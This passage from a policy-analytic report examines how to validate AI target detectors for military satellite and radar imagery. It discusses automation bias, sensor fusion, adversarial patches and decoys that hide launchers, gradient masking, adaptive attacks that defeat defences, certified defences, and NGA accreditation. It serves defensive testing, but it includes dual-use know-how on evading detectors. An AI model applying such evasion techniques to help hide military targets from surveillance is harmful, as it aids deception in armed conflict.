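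An older US Air Force experiment, reported in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), comes closer to that comparison. Twelve volunteers searched for a real Scud missile launcher, which stood near two other vehicles, in radar images taken from an aircraft. Each volunteer saw 180 images without help and the same 180 with four cue boxes, which an algorithm had placed on unusually bright spots.

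The volunteers found the launcher 79 percent of the time both with and without the boxes, but their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale when they had boxes. They found it in 88 percent of images when the boxes marked all three vehicles, and in 71 percent when all four boxes were on empty ground or trees.

The drop from 79 to 71 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures cover different sets of images. The 79 percent covers all 180, whereas the 71 percent covers only the third in which the algorithm missed every vehicle, and those images may have been harder for people too. The volunteers also had no operational experience with radar. However, their task was to find a launcher that was always there, so they had a reason to keep searching when the boxes looked wrong. An analyst does not know whether a real image contains anything and might give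 up sooner.

False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a good detector. See and colleagues describe a 1986 study of radar imagery in which people picked the right target 67 percent of the time without help and 90 percent of the time with a system that produced one false alarm per image. With three false alarms per image, their accuracy was again 67 percent. An opponent with enough cheap decoys could therefore reduce the detector's value even if analysts rejected most of the decoys.

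Evidence from other fields is plentiful but harder to apply. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answer 14 percent of the time and the public 23 percent. In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9 percent of trials.

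Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the public. With two possible answers, the public did hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take the AI's advice.

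The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when testing was still under way. Relying more on a tested system is generally sensible, but a good test record would not show that an opponent had learned to fool a detector. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. If analysts behave the same way, a short introductory course might increase their reliance on a detector.

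Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, and the studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence or none. But in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five domain experts accepted a drone's false report of a person in the scene, and the software's explanations of its decisions made automation bias worse.

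Another experiment, *Automation*, compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. The aid caused the errors of omission, but people who had it did modestly better on all the other events. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, automatic detection also improved the performance of 28 soldiers in a virtual environment. A detector can therefore help analysts most of the time and still make them more likely to miss a target that an opponent has hidden from it.

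### Three sensors instead of one

Other sensors might detect what the network and the analysts miss. Zhang and colleagues built their RAND study around a scenario in which the US military searches for a valuable enemy asset with optical images, radar images and intercepted signals. A separate AI system analyses each source, fusion software combines the detections, and people review the positive results. The argument for combining sensors is that a pattern designed to fool one kind of sensor does not work on the others.

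How much this helps depends on the rule for combining detections. Suppose all three sensors cover the 100,000 tiles from the earlier example, with recalls of 90 percent for optical, 80 percent for radar and 50 percent for signals. Each raises false alarms on 1 percent of empty tiles, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a tile | Recall, no attack | Recall, optical detector defeated | Recall, optical defeated and radios silent | False alarms |
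|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical detector alone | 90% | 0% | 0% | 998 |
| Any one of the three | 99% | 90% | 80% | about 2,960 |
| At least two of the three | 85% | 40% | 0% | about 30 |

If any one sensor can trigger an alert, the opponent gains little by defeating the optical detector, but the analysts have three times as many false alarms to clear. Requiring a majority of sensors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets an opponent hide from the whole system by fooling one detector and turning off its own radios. Radio silence is an old precaution that requires no knowledge of AI.

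The signals system may be easy to fool even when the opponent has to transmit. Zhang and colleagues tested speaker-identification software on Mandarin recordings, and it was right 82 percent of the time on average. An adversarial attack designed for speech software cut this to 70 percent, while simply lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 percent.

Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against majority voting, and cite a fatal accident as an example. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

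Zhang and colleagues recommend fusion software that keeps a running record of every object and matches each new detection to it, even if the label changes. This would help if one sensor detected a launcher yesterday and another missed it today, but not if no sensor has detected it. The RAND scenario assumes that at least one of the three sensors always detects the target. Zhang and colleagues did not test a combined system. They base their argument for fusion on the crash, earlier research into combined models, and the physical differences between sensors.

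### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden on video. They write that even if a patch on its roof worked 99 percent of the time, the AI would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds (one frame in 100, at 30 frames a second), often enough for software to follow it.

According to an endnote, this assumes the errors are uncorrelated, meaning that the result in one frame has no bearing on the next. If so, the vehicle would have a 95 percent chance of at least one detection within ten seconds. But consecutive frames are nearly identical. In a thirtieth of a second, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves about 0.3 m, and the camera's angle and height barely change. If a patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. The drone flights by Zhang and colleagues support this, since their patches' effect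 depended heavily on altitude, which a drone can hold for a long time.

If the result changes only when the view does, about every 30 seconds, and the patch still works 99 percent of the time, the average wait for a detection is 50 minutes instead of 3.3 seconds. The vehicle then has an 82 percent chance of finishing a ten-minute drive undetected.

Isolated detections may not be much use either. Tracking software often waits for several detections in a row before it starts a track, so that false alarms don't fill the screen. If it needs three in a row and the errors are independent, the average wait is about nine hours. More tolerant software could link single detections 3.3 seconds apart, but the vehicle would have moved 33 m between them. Linking them might work on an empty desert road but would be much harder in traffic. When the patch's failures cluster, the vehicle stays hidden for longer,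 but each cluster lasts long enough to start a convincing track.

A defender can give an adversarial patch more chances to fail by changing the view, for example by circling the vehicle with a drone at varying heights. Simulated decals lost their effect at steep angles. A satellite that takes one still image per pass gives the defender far fewer chances to catch a failure. If it takes one image a day and the patch works 99 percent of the time, the average wait for a detection is 100 days.

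### Shared blind spots

Proposals to run several models on the same image are also weak because the models' errors may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues suggest using different models for objects of different sizes, or giving a model enlarged and reduced copies of each image, because a patch that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at every scale. Their patches were sensitive to scale, but an opponent who expected this defence could optimise a patch against several models and scales at once.

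Two models help most when they miss different targets. If each misses a share m of the targets, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the models' misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same targets. In the earlier example, with 200 targets and m = 0.1, two independent models would both miss 2 targets. That number would rise to 11 at ρ = 0.5 and 20 at ρ = 1, where the second model would catch none of the targets the first missed. An agency that assumed independence when ρ was 0.5 would miss more than five times as many targets as it expected.

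Models trained on the same images probably make correlated misses even without an attack, because the gaps in those images affect all of them. An attack that transfers between the models increases the correlation.

RAND's own figures show how badly a vote could fail. Zhang and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 photographs into three parts and trained a separate model on each, so that one model could replace another if an opponent stole it. Under the same black-box attack, the models were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time. A majority vote is right only when at least two of the three models are, so a vote could have been right at most 18 percent of the time. Better detectors might do much better against a painted pattern, but training each model on different images did not make their errors independent.

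Optical and radar detectors should share fewer errors, because their images record different physical properties. But a developer might label the radar images by looking at clearer optical images of the same place. A launcher under a net could then go unlabelled in both sets of images, and both detectors would learn to ignore it.

Sensors can also fail together because of the order in which the agency uses them. If it orders a radar image only after the optical detector finds something, a disguise that defeats the optical detector also prevents the radar image from being taken. To get the full benefit of a second sensor, the agency has to point it at some places where the first one found nothing, which leaves less satellite time for other requests.

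## What a validation would have to show

A validation gathers evidence that a model is fit for a stated use, so testers first need a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. The claim should specify the targets, the sensor and the opponent, which "the detector is 95 percent accurate" does not. The first part of a testable claim might be that version 4.2 of the detector, at a threshold of 0.4, finds at least 95 percent of the missile launchers parked in the open in 0.3 m satellite images of two named regions, in every season. The second part might be that it still finds at least 80 percent of them when an opponent who knows its design, but not its weights, spends up to $5,000 on disguising each launcher.

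Changing any part of a claim makes it a new claim. If the agency raises the threshold to 0.5 or buys images from another satellite, the old results count only to the extent that someone can show the change makes no difference.

A validation must set a limit on the opponent's means, because no detector can find a launcher in a tunnel. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to ask four things about each AI system: whether an opponent wants to interfere with it, what the opponent could plausibly do to its outputs, what that would cost, and what the countermeasures would cost. Testers can use the answers to choose which attacks to try. The validation also needs a baseline of what analysts would find at the same sites without the network.

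### Average, worst condition and attack

If a test set has 900 images of launchers in summer and 100 in snow, a detector that finds 98 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second has an average recall of 94 percent, which hides its poor performance in snow. Reporting the worst-condition figure, 60 percent, reveals that weakness but gives little indication of how the detector would perform under attack. A detector could do equally well in every season by relying on smooth, pale metal to recognise aircraft, then fail in all of them when the opponent puts tyres on its aircraft.

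Defences differ much more in their worst results than in their averages. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences with 94 patches and 11 detectors. The targets were pedestrians, so the scores do not carry over to satellite images. The table gives average precision for people who carry patches meant to hide them. Without a defence, the mean was 31 percent.

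| Defence | Mean over attacks and detectors | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 77% | 56% |
| PAD | 76% | 41% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% |
| LGS | 72% | 30% |
| Zmask | 57% | 6% |

A buyer who saw only the means would have no reason to prefer any of the first three, but their worst results differ by up to 15 points.

Even the lowest result in such a table comes from one attack on every image, whereas an opponent can fit the disguise to the vehicle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. For recall, that gives:

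R = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ rₐ(xᵢ)

Here rₐ(xᵢ) is 1 if the detector finds target i under attack a, and 0 if it misses. If three disguises each hide 30 of 100 launchers, recall is 70 percent against any one of them. But if no two disguises hide the same launcher, R is only 10 percent. An opponent might not know which disguise suits which launcher, so R is a lower limit on recall against those three disguises.

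### How many examples a test needs

To estimate a recall of p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, testers need about this many targets:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

For a recall of 95 percent and a margin of 2 points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 targets. If one tile in 1,000 holds a target, testers who draw tiles at random must look through about 456,000 tiles to find that many. At five seconds a tile, this would take one person 633 hours, or about four months of full-time work.

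A detector that finds all 300 launchers in a test could still have a true miss rate of one in a hundred. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when m is about 1 percent. Ruling out a miss rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes a test of about 3,000 launchers with no misses.

These formulas are valid only for independent examples. Suppose the 456 launchers come from 12 bases, with 38 images of each. Images of one base show the same ground, buildings and paint, so the detector tends to succeed or fail on them together. The effective number of examples is n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of images, k is the number per base, and ρ is the correlation between results at the same base. With ρ at 0.3, the 456 images are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2 points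 to 7.

Validating a claim about every condition requires many more test targets. Four seasons, two sensors and three regions make 24 combinations, and 456 targets in each come to nearly 11,000. RarePlanes, one of the larger public collections, has about 14,700 real aircraft in all. With only 50 targets per combination, testers will have trouble identifying the worst one. Even if true recall were 95 percent everywhere, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one combination showed 88 percent or less by luck. Testers would need to retest the apparent worst combination on new images before relying on the result.

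### When the opponent chooses the images

These calculations are valid only if future launchers resemble a random sample from the population the test launchers came from, and an opponent can deliberately ensure that they don't.

Suppose one launcher in 1,000 stands under a striped net, and the detector misses all of those launchers. A random test of 300 launchers has a 74 percent chance of including none of them. Even a test of every launcher would show the nets lowering recall by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the opponent then puts striped nets over its whole force, recall falls to zero. A larger random test would only measure more precisely how well the detector works before the opponent reacts.

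Testers therefore have to search for the striped net. If they find a disguise within the stated budget that pushes recall below 80 percent, the claim is false. If they find none, they know only that they did not succeed with the access and time they had. Statistics become useful again once the attack is fixed, since testing 456 launchers carrying one pattern would show how well that pattern works.

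### Rare targets, doubtful labels and synthetic images

Testers can avoid searching 456,000 tiles by measuring recall and false alarms separately. About 10,000 random tiles are enough to estimate a 1 percent false-alarm rate to within 0.2 points. To measure recall, testers need launchers whose positions they learned without using the detector, for instance from another sensor or from their own army's exercises. If they used only launchers that the detector had flagged, they would leave out the ones it missed, and measured recall would be near 100 percent.

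Only 40 images of a new type of launcher may exist. If the detector finds the launcher in 38 of them, its estimated detection rate is 95 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 99 percent. The agency should report that range.

The labels in a test set may also be wrong. Suppose a set of images contains 100 launchers, the labellers mark 80, and the detector finds 76 of those but only 4 of the other 20. The test would measure recall at 95 percent instead of the true 80 percent, and would count the 4 unlabelled launchers the detector found as false alarms. This risk is serious in radar images, where Israeli experts in an experiment by Setter and colleagues found only about 64 percent of targets unaided.

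Two people who label the images separately can estimate how many targets they both missed. If one marks 80 launchers, the other marks 75, and 60 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 75 / 60, or 100. Together they marked 95, so they both missed about five. The estimate is too low if the same camouflage nets hid launchers from both people. Testing on vehicles that a ground team has parked and mapped avoids this problem because their locations are already known.

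Synthetic images let testers vary snow, sun and camera angle easily, so they are useful for finding conditions where the detector might fail. Testers then have to confirm each failure on real images, because a simulation can overstate or understate a weakness. Hartnett and colleagues' patches worked when inserted digitally into desert footage, but not when printed. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that a printed patch had a stronger effect than a digital one in tests with cars on a street. The printed patch cut an undefended detector's mean confidence to 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the digital patch.

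### Attackers who know the defence

A developer who knows that a detector is fragile will usually add a defence, and the defence can pass a test only because the attacker in the test didn't know about it. For example, a developer might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the network. The slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient no longer shows which way to change the pixels, and a standard gradient attack fails. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network underneath is as fragile as before, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then put it back to check the result.

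*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests without such attacks "of very limited utility". Trying an adaptive attack is not enough if the attempt is half-hearted. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that these attacks cannot be automated. A validation therefore needs skilled people to study each defence.

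The attackers in a test should, at a minimum, know which defence the model uses. Only a few defences are popular, as with backbones, so an opponent that doesn't know which one an agency uses can train its own copy of the model with each.

### Adversarial training and ARMOR

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training set. In its standard form, developers minimise:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max_δ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

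For each image xᵢ with label yᵢ, an inner search looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the error L. The developers then adjust the weights of the model f to reduce that error. Training with this search requires several times as much computation, and prepares the model only for the kinds of change the search covers.

Detectors trained for robustness still lose considerable accuracy under attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) discusses RobustDet, which classifies each image as clean or attacked and uses different weights for each type. RobustDet outperformed two forms of adversarial training on both types, but its mAP was at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

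ARMOR, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the inner search with two steps that take little computation. They first tune a detector on ordinary aerial images of cars, then on copies in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and every car has a patch of random pixels in the middle. In the last stage they mix ordinary backgrounds back in. The random patches train the detector to recognise a car with something on its roof, and the black backgrounds stop it relying on the road.

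They tested it on YOLOv3 with footage of the street and car park that Du and colleagues had used. The table gives the average confidence for real cars, alongside the figure for the same detector after ordinary tuning.

| Test | Ordinary tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, patch made for the original, untuned detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, patch made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
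| Street, printed patch made for the original detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, patch made for the detector under test | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can harden an overhead detector with little loss of performance on clean images. A patch of random pixels left ARMOR's confidence at 0.87, so covering part of the roof explains only a small part of the drop to 0.62 under attack. The other defences in the comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against the same class of attack. For three of them, the patch targeted only the underlying network, so an attack that also targeted the added defence could have lowered their scores further.

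Wang and colleagues then attacked ARMOR in five other ways. One was less effective than the original attack, and the other four lowered confidence to 0.57, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.48. The attack that reached 0.48, below the usual threshold of 0.5, simply started the optimisation from a random pattern. If they changed one setting at a time, as their description suggests, combining the changes might lower confidence further.

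An average confidence of 0.62 also hides individual failures. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they followed a bell curve, about 27 percent of the cars would fall below 0.5 and not appear on the analyst's screen. Average precision would not reveal these misses. Under the attack that cut the ordinarily tuned detector's confidence to 0.14, its average precision was still 0.95, because the cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture. A much lower threshold would have recovered most of them on that street, but in a broad search of countryside it could produce more false alarms than analysts could handle.

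The toy-car tests show that making a detector more robust to patches can make it less robust to ordinary changes. With motion blur and no attack, ARMOR scored 0.65 and the ordinarily tuned detector 0.95. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies more on the car's own appearance, which blur changes.

The street test used 63 images from the end of a video whose first 780 images supplied the training set, so it contains far fewer than 63 independent scenes. The tests with printed patches compared patched cars only with unpatched ones, and none of the images came from a satellite. The result is therefore evidence about cars seen by low cameras at two sites, when the developer has labelled images of the same site.

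### Patch detectors

Another approach leaves the vehicle detector unchanged and adds a second network to detect patches. Van Etten first tried this with ten patches from earlier papers, which he pasted onto 1,667 tiles from RarePlanes. His patch detector had an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images. But the test used the same ten patches as the training, so the score shows only that the network can recognise patches it was trained on.

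His later experiment with 24 patches is more informative, because only ten of them were in the training set. The average F1 score was 0.75 on those ten and 0.64 on the other fourteen, and the detector almost missed the two black-and-white patches. An opponent who knew of the patch detector would look for more patterns like those two. A proper test would therefore optimise new patterns against the vehicle detector and the patch detector at once, so that each pattern hides both the vehicle and itself.

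Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks easily defeated some defences, including SAC, which outlines patches and removes them. PAD held up well, partly because it depends on a large, complex network that is hard to attack with gradient-based methods. But PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so a scene of 4,600 tiles would take one machine about 38 hours.

Accuracy at locating patches is a poor measure of how well a defence works. NAPGuard located patches most accurately in the tests, but NutNet, which was average at locating them, did best at restoring detection of the people they had hidden. A defence can also introduce errors. In trials with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. Testers of an overhead imagery system would therefore have to count the unpatched vehicles that the defence removes.

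Training on more varied patches helped some patch detectors more than others. After retraining on part of the 94,000-image collection, SAC raised average precision from 4 to 71 percent against a type of patch missing from its new training data. Ad-YOLO improved only from 18 to 22 percent against the same type.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging* (Braun, Reisman and colleagues, 2022) compared broader kinds of defence, which check detections against known patterns of activity, look for oddities in the network's internal values, or borrow from biological vision. The last did best, improving on ordinary training variations by up to 34.6 percent and on a model trained without them by up to 80.4 percent. Relative gains are hard to use in a validation, since an 80 percent improvement could mean a rise from 10 to 18 percent or from 50 to 90.

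### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch below a certain size can change the answer on a given image. One method covers parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it lies. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, the procedure will return that label whatever the patch looks like. *MRCert* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images that the defence both labels correctly and certifies.

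The proof removes the need to guess what an attacker might try, as long as the patch stays within the permitted size. But early versions certified very little, because ordinary classifiers do badly on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained two classifiers on masked pictures of traffic signs. Against patches covering 2.4 percent of the picture, the certified share rose from 1.7 to 53.5 percent for one and from 4.8 to 60.0 percent for the other. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points, respectively.

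Each picture needed 666 passes through the network, the number required to test 36 masks singly and in every pair. A satellite scene of 4,600 tiles would need about three million passes.

Guarantees are weaker when an image contains many objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list the objects in everyday photographs, and keeps about 94 percent of the undefended model's average precision. Its certified precision is 56 percent at a certified recall of 50 percent, which means an attacker could hide up to half the objects without breaking the guarantee.

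For detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which uses a robust classifier to judge where objects are and compares the result with an ordinary detector's boxes. Zheng and colleagues measured DetectorGuard against one real attack on YOLOv3. Average precision was 32 percent with no defence, 69 percent with DetectorGuard, and 87 percent with NutNet, which offers no guarantee. A buyer has to choose between NutNet's better result against known patches and DetectorGuard's proof, which covers unknown ones.

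Proofs that rely on masks are hard to apply to overhead images. At 0.3 m per pixel, a mask big enough to cover a patch on a car's roof would hide most of the car, so no classifier could confirm that the car was there. More of a large aircraft or ship would remain visible. The proof also no longer holds if the opponent uses more patches than it allows for, or covers a whole aircraft with tyres.

### RAND's shelved models and shuffled pixels

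Zhang and colleagues tried two defences on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The first was to keep spare models, each trained on a different third of the data. If an opponent steals the weights of the model in use, the developer switches to a spare, and the opponent's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box one.

Splitting the data did more harm than the switch could repair. Under a black-box attack, the three models were 10 to 12 percent accurate, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shelving makes sense only when theft is very likely. Even then the gain is small, because a stolen model trained on all the data was still right 8 percent of the time. They don't report the three spares' accuracy on unattacked images, so some of the loss may have occurred because the spares were weaker models even without an attack.

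The second defence was to scramble the image in a secret way before the network receives it, for example by shuffling the pixels. The researchers report that this made attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew about the model, but they give no accuracy under attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by 20 percent, because convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and shuffling disrupts those patterns. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to accept that loss every day to guard against an occasional attack.

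They also did not test what happens when the opponent learns of the defence. Shuffling only rearranges pixels, so anyone who has the weights and the secret order can calculate the gradient for the shuffled image and move each value back to its original place. The attack then works as well as it would on an ordinary network. The defence therefore depends on keeping the order secret, and an insider who could steal the weights could probably steal the order too.

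### The Air Force study of 2023

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, found that researchers had mostly studied attacks that need unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary security would probably prevent. It also found that researchers had relied on benchmark collections that cannot simulate a real attack, that their defenses against known attacks fail against new ones, and that the effect of attacks on people who work with AI was not well understood.

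The first finding is weaker than it sounds because an attack built on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one, as the same chapter later points out. Part of the second finding was that greater robustness often reduces performance, and that nobody understood this trade-off even on benchmarks. The committee recommended that the Air Force fund research to measure it.

Later work has answered this in part. ARMOR's results show the trade-off for one detector on one street, where the detector lost 0.04 in confidence on clean images and gained 0.48 under attack. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark covers many more attacks, but on pedestrian detection. DARPA has planned the operational tests that the committee found missing, using a drone and a ground vehicle. Later work has addressed the third finding least. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets received wrong advice about aircraft, but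 nobody had altered the pictures to deceive a model.

### Testing the whole workflow

A test of disguises needs to compare the optimised pattern with bare vehicles and with two controls of the same size, a plain panel and a random pattern. The effect of the controls varies, so testers have to measure it each time. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* found in digital tests on aircraft that noise patches had a much smaller effect than optimised patches of similar size. In Woo and Lee's tests on car roofs, however, a random patch caused nearly three quarters of the loss that the optimised patch did.

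The people who search for attacks should not work for the developer, who benefits when they find none. The National Academies recommend red teams that work closely with the testers, so that each weakness they discover becomes a regular test. A red team should report how much access and time it had, and every attack that failed as well as those that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers had shown only their best examples. An agency that planned its defenses around those examples would spend money on the wrong threat.

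A pattern that works on a computer then has to work outdoors, at the resolution and angle of the sensor named in the claim. For a satellite, testers could park their own vehicles at scattered sites and wait for it to pass. If a pattern fails in all 59 of 59 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds less than 5 percent of the time. With ten vehicles far enough apart to count as independent, that takes six clear passes.

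The validation would have to include analysts because commanders rely on the final report. Testers would give the same scenes to two comparable groups of analysts, one with the network and one without. The analysts would work at their normal pace and choose which images to open. Some scenes would contain disguised targets, and the analysts would not be warned. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent in the share of targets reported, each group would need about 290 targets, and more if a few analysts handle them all. Such a trial would be costly, but no combination of detector scores can replace it.

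Testing will miss some weaknesses. The National Academies call it intractable to try all possible backdoor triggers, and recommend software that monitors a model in use and responds when its performance leaves an expected range. Testers can check this software by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model, triggering it and seeing whether the software responds. Software that responds only to a large drop in performance would still miss an opponent who hides three launchers for a weekend, so the agency also needs the random checks of unflagged tiles.

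Finally, the evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 23 of 456 test launchers. Both have a recall of 95 percent, but if the new version misses a different 23, it may have a weakness that no red team has examined. Testers should compare the two versions target by target. If the developer has changed a defence, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires a new adaptive attack on the changed version. Even an update to the sensor's software can change the images enough to matter, according to the National Academies.

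This is hard to reconcile with RAND's reliance on developers installing a fix within hours. The agency could run its stored test images automatically after every update, and recall the red team whenever the design, the defence or the source of the training data changes. Until the red team finished, analysts would be using a detector whose resistance to attack had been measured only on an earlier version.

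## What current accreditation checks

In the United States, NGA accredits imagery models through its Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) scheme. NGA has made public the scheme's aims but not the tests a model must pass, so outsiders can compare the scheme with a full validation only in broad terms.

### From a pilot to a 90-day campaign

Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced AGAIM as a pilot on 30 August 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, he wanted the pilot to lead to common standards for GEOINT models across the Pentagon, and it was to cover generative AI as well as ordinary computer vision. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024) reports that he linked the pilot to the laws of armed conflict, which require forces to distinguish military from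 civilian objects.

Nine months later, Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by another intelligence organisation. He said NGA had also set criteria for a model card, a short standard document that usually gives a model's intended use, training data and test results. He invited others in the field to apply and promised a "swift and repeatable" process, unlike an "onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval government software needs before it can run on official networks.

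In May 2026, SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that NGA was inviting companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation campaign. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives the closing date as 21 July. The campaign may have run from about 22 April to that date, but 21 July may instead have been the application deadline, in which case some reviews would have finished later.

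SpaceNews reported that accreditation could help a company win a contract, because accredited models count as vetted for operational use. NGA has not made clear whether analysts may use unaccredited models. Whitworth "encouraged" developers to apply, which suggests that accreditation was voluntary for outside developers in 2025.

As of early October 2026, NGA does not appear to have published the campaign's results or announced any accredited model since the first two, though it may have done so on classified networks. In July 2026 it asked companies about future analytic technologies in a notice that only people with a top-secret clearance could read. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) connects that request with the agency's accreditation work.

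### What the assessors look at

NGA (2024) wrote in a press release that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". "Robustness" here describes the developer's procedures and gives little indication of whether the model resists attack. If a developer keeps its test images separate from its training images, documents its labels and repeats every measurement, an assessor could reasonably approve those procedures even if nobody had ever tried to hide a launcher from the model.

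NGA's 2025 capabilities guide describes a broader role for the pilot, which is to "test, evaluate, validate, and certify" models. If NGA's own staff run the tests on images the developer has never seen, the developer cannot tune the model to those images. NGA has not said publicly who runs the tests or which images they use.

The basis for grading also seems to have changed. In 2024, Federal News Network quoted Whitworth saying that NGA would judge a model's maturity, "just the quality of the model", and not necessarily its autonomy. The 2025 guide lists four accreditation levels, which depend on the model's use and level of autonomy. This is a better basis because the harm from an error depends on how the model's output is used. An analyst can reject a false detection, but a drone that acts on its own detections may have nobody to correct it. The difference already matters because one of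 NGA's listed objectives is to supply the armed forces with models for autonomous systems.

Whitworth's main concern was positive identification, meaning certainty that an object is what the model labels it. He told DefenseScoop that a mistake could force the United States or an alliance to apologise. This concern is chiefly about false detections, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher, whereas an opponent who hides a launcher is trying to cause a missed detection.

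A developer can improve precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse. Suppose a test includes 200 launchers, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 draws 100 boxes, of which 99 are right. Its 99 percent precision looks excellent to an assessor worried about striking the wrong object, but the detector has missed just over half the launchers. The high threshold also makes deception easier. An opponent can hide a launcher that scores 0.92 by lowering its score by just over 0.02, whereas a threshold of 0.4 would require a drop of just over 0.52. An accreditation would therefore need to record precision, recall and recall under attack, all at the threshold that analysts will use.

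### Other rules on testing

NGA bases its responsible-AI programme partly on two sets of principles from 2020. Under the Pentagon's principles, every AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses, auditable data sources, and testing within those uses throughout its life. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asks those agencies to build resilience and minimise the potential for adversarial influence. That comes close to asking for attack tests, but neither set specifies an attack to test against or a pass mark.

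Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is binding and more specific, and it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Testers must show that these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, and must run regression tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. A detector that only sorts images for analysts is not a weapon system, but the directive could apply if the same detector helped a drone select targets.

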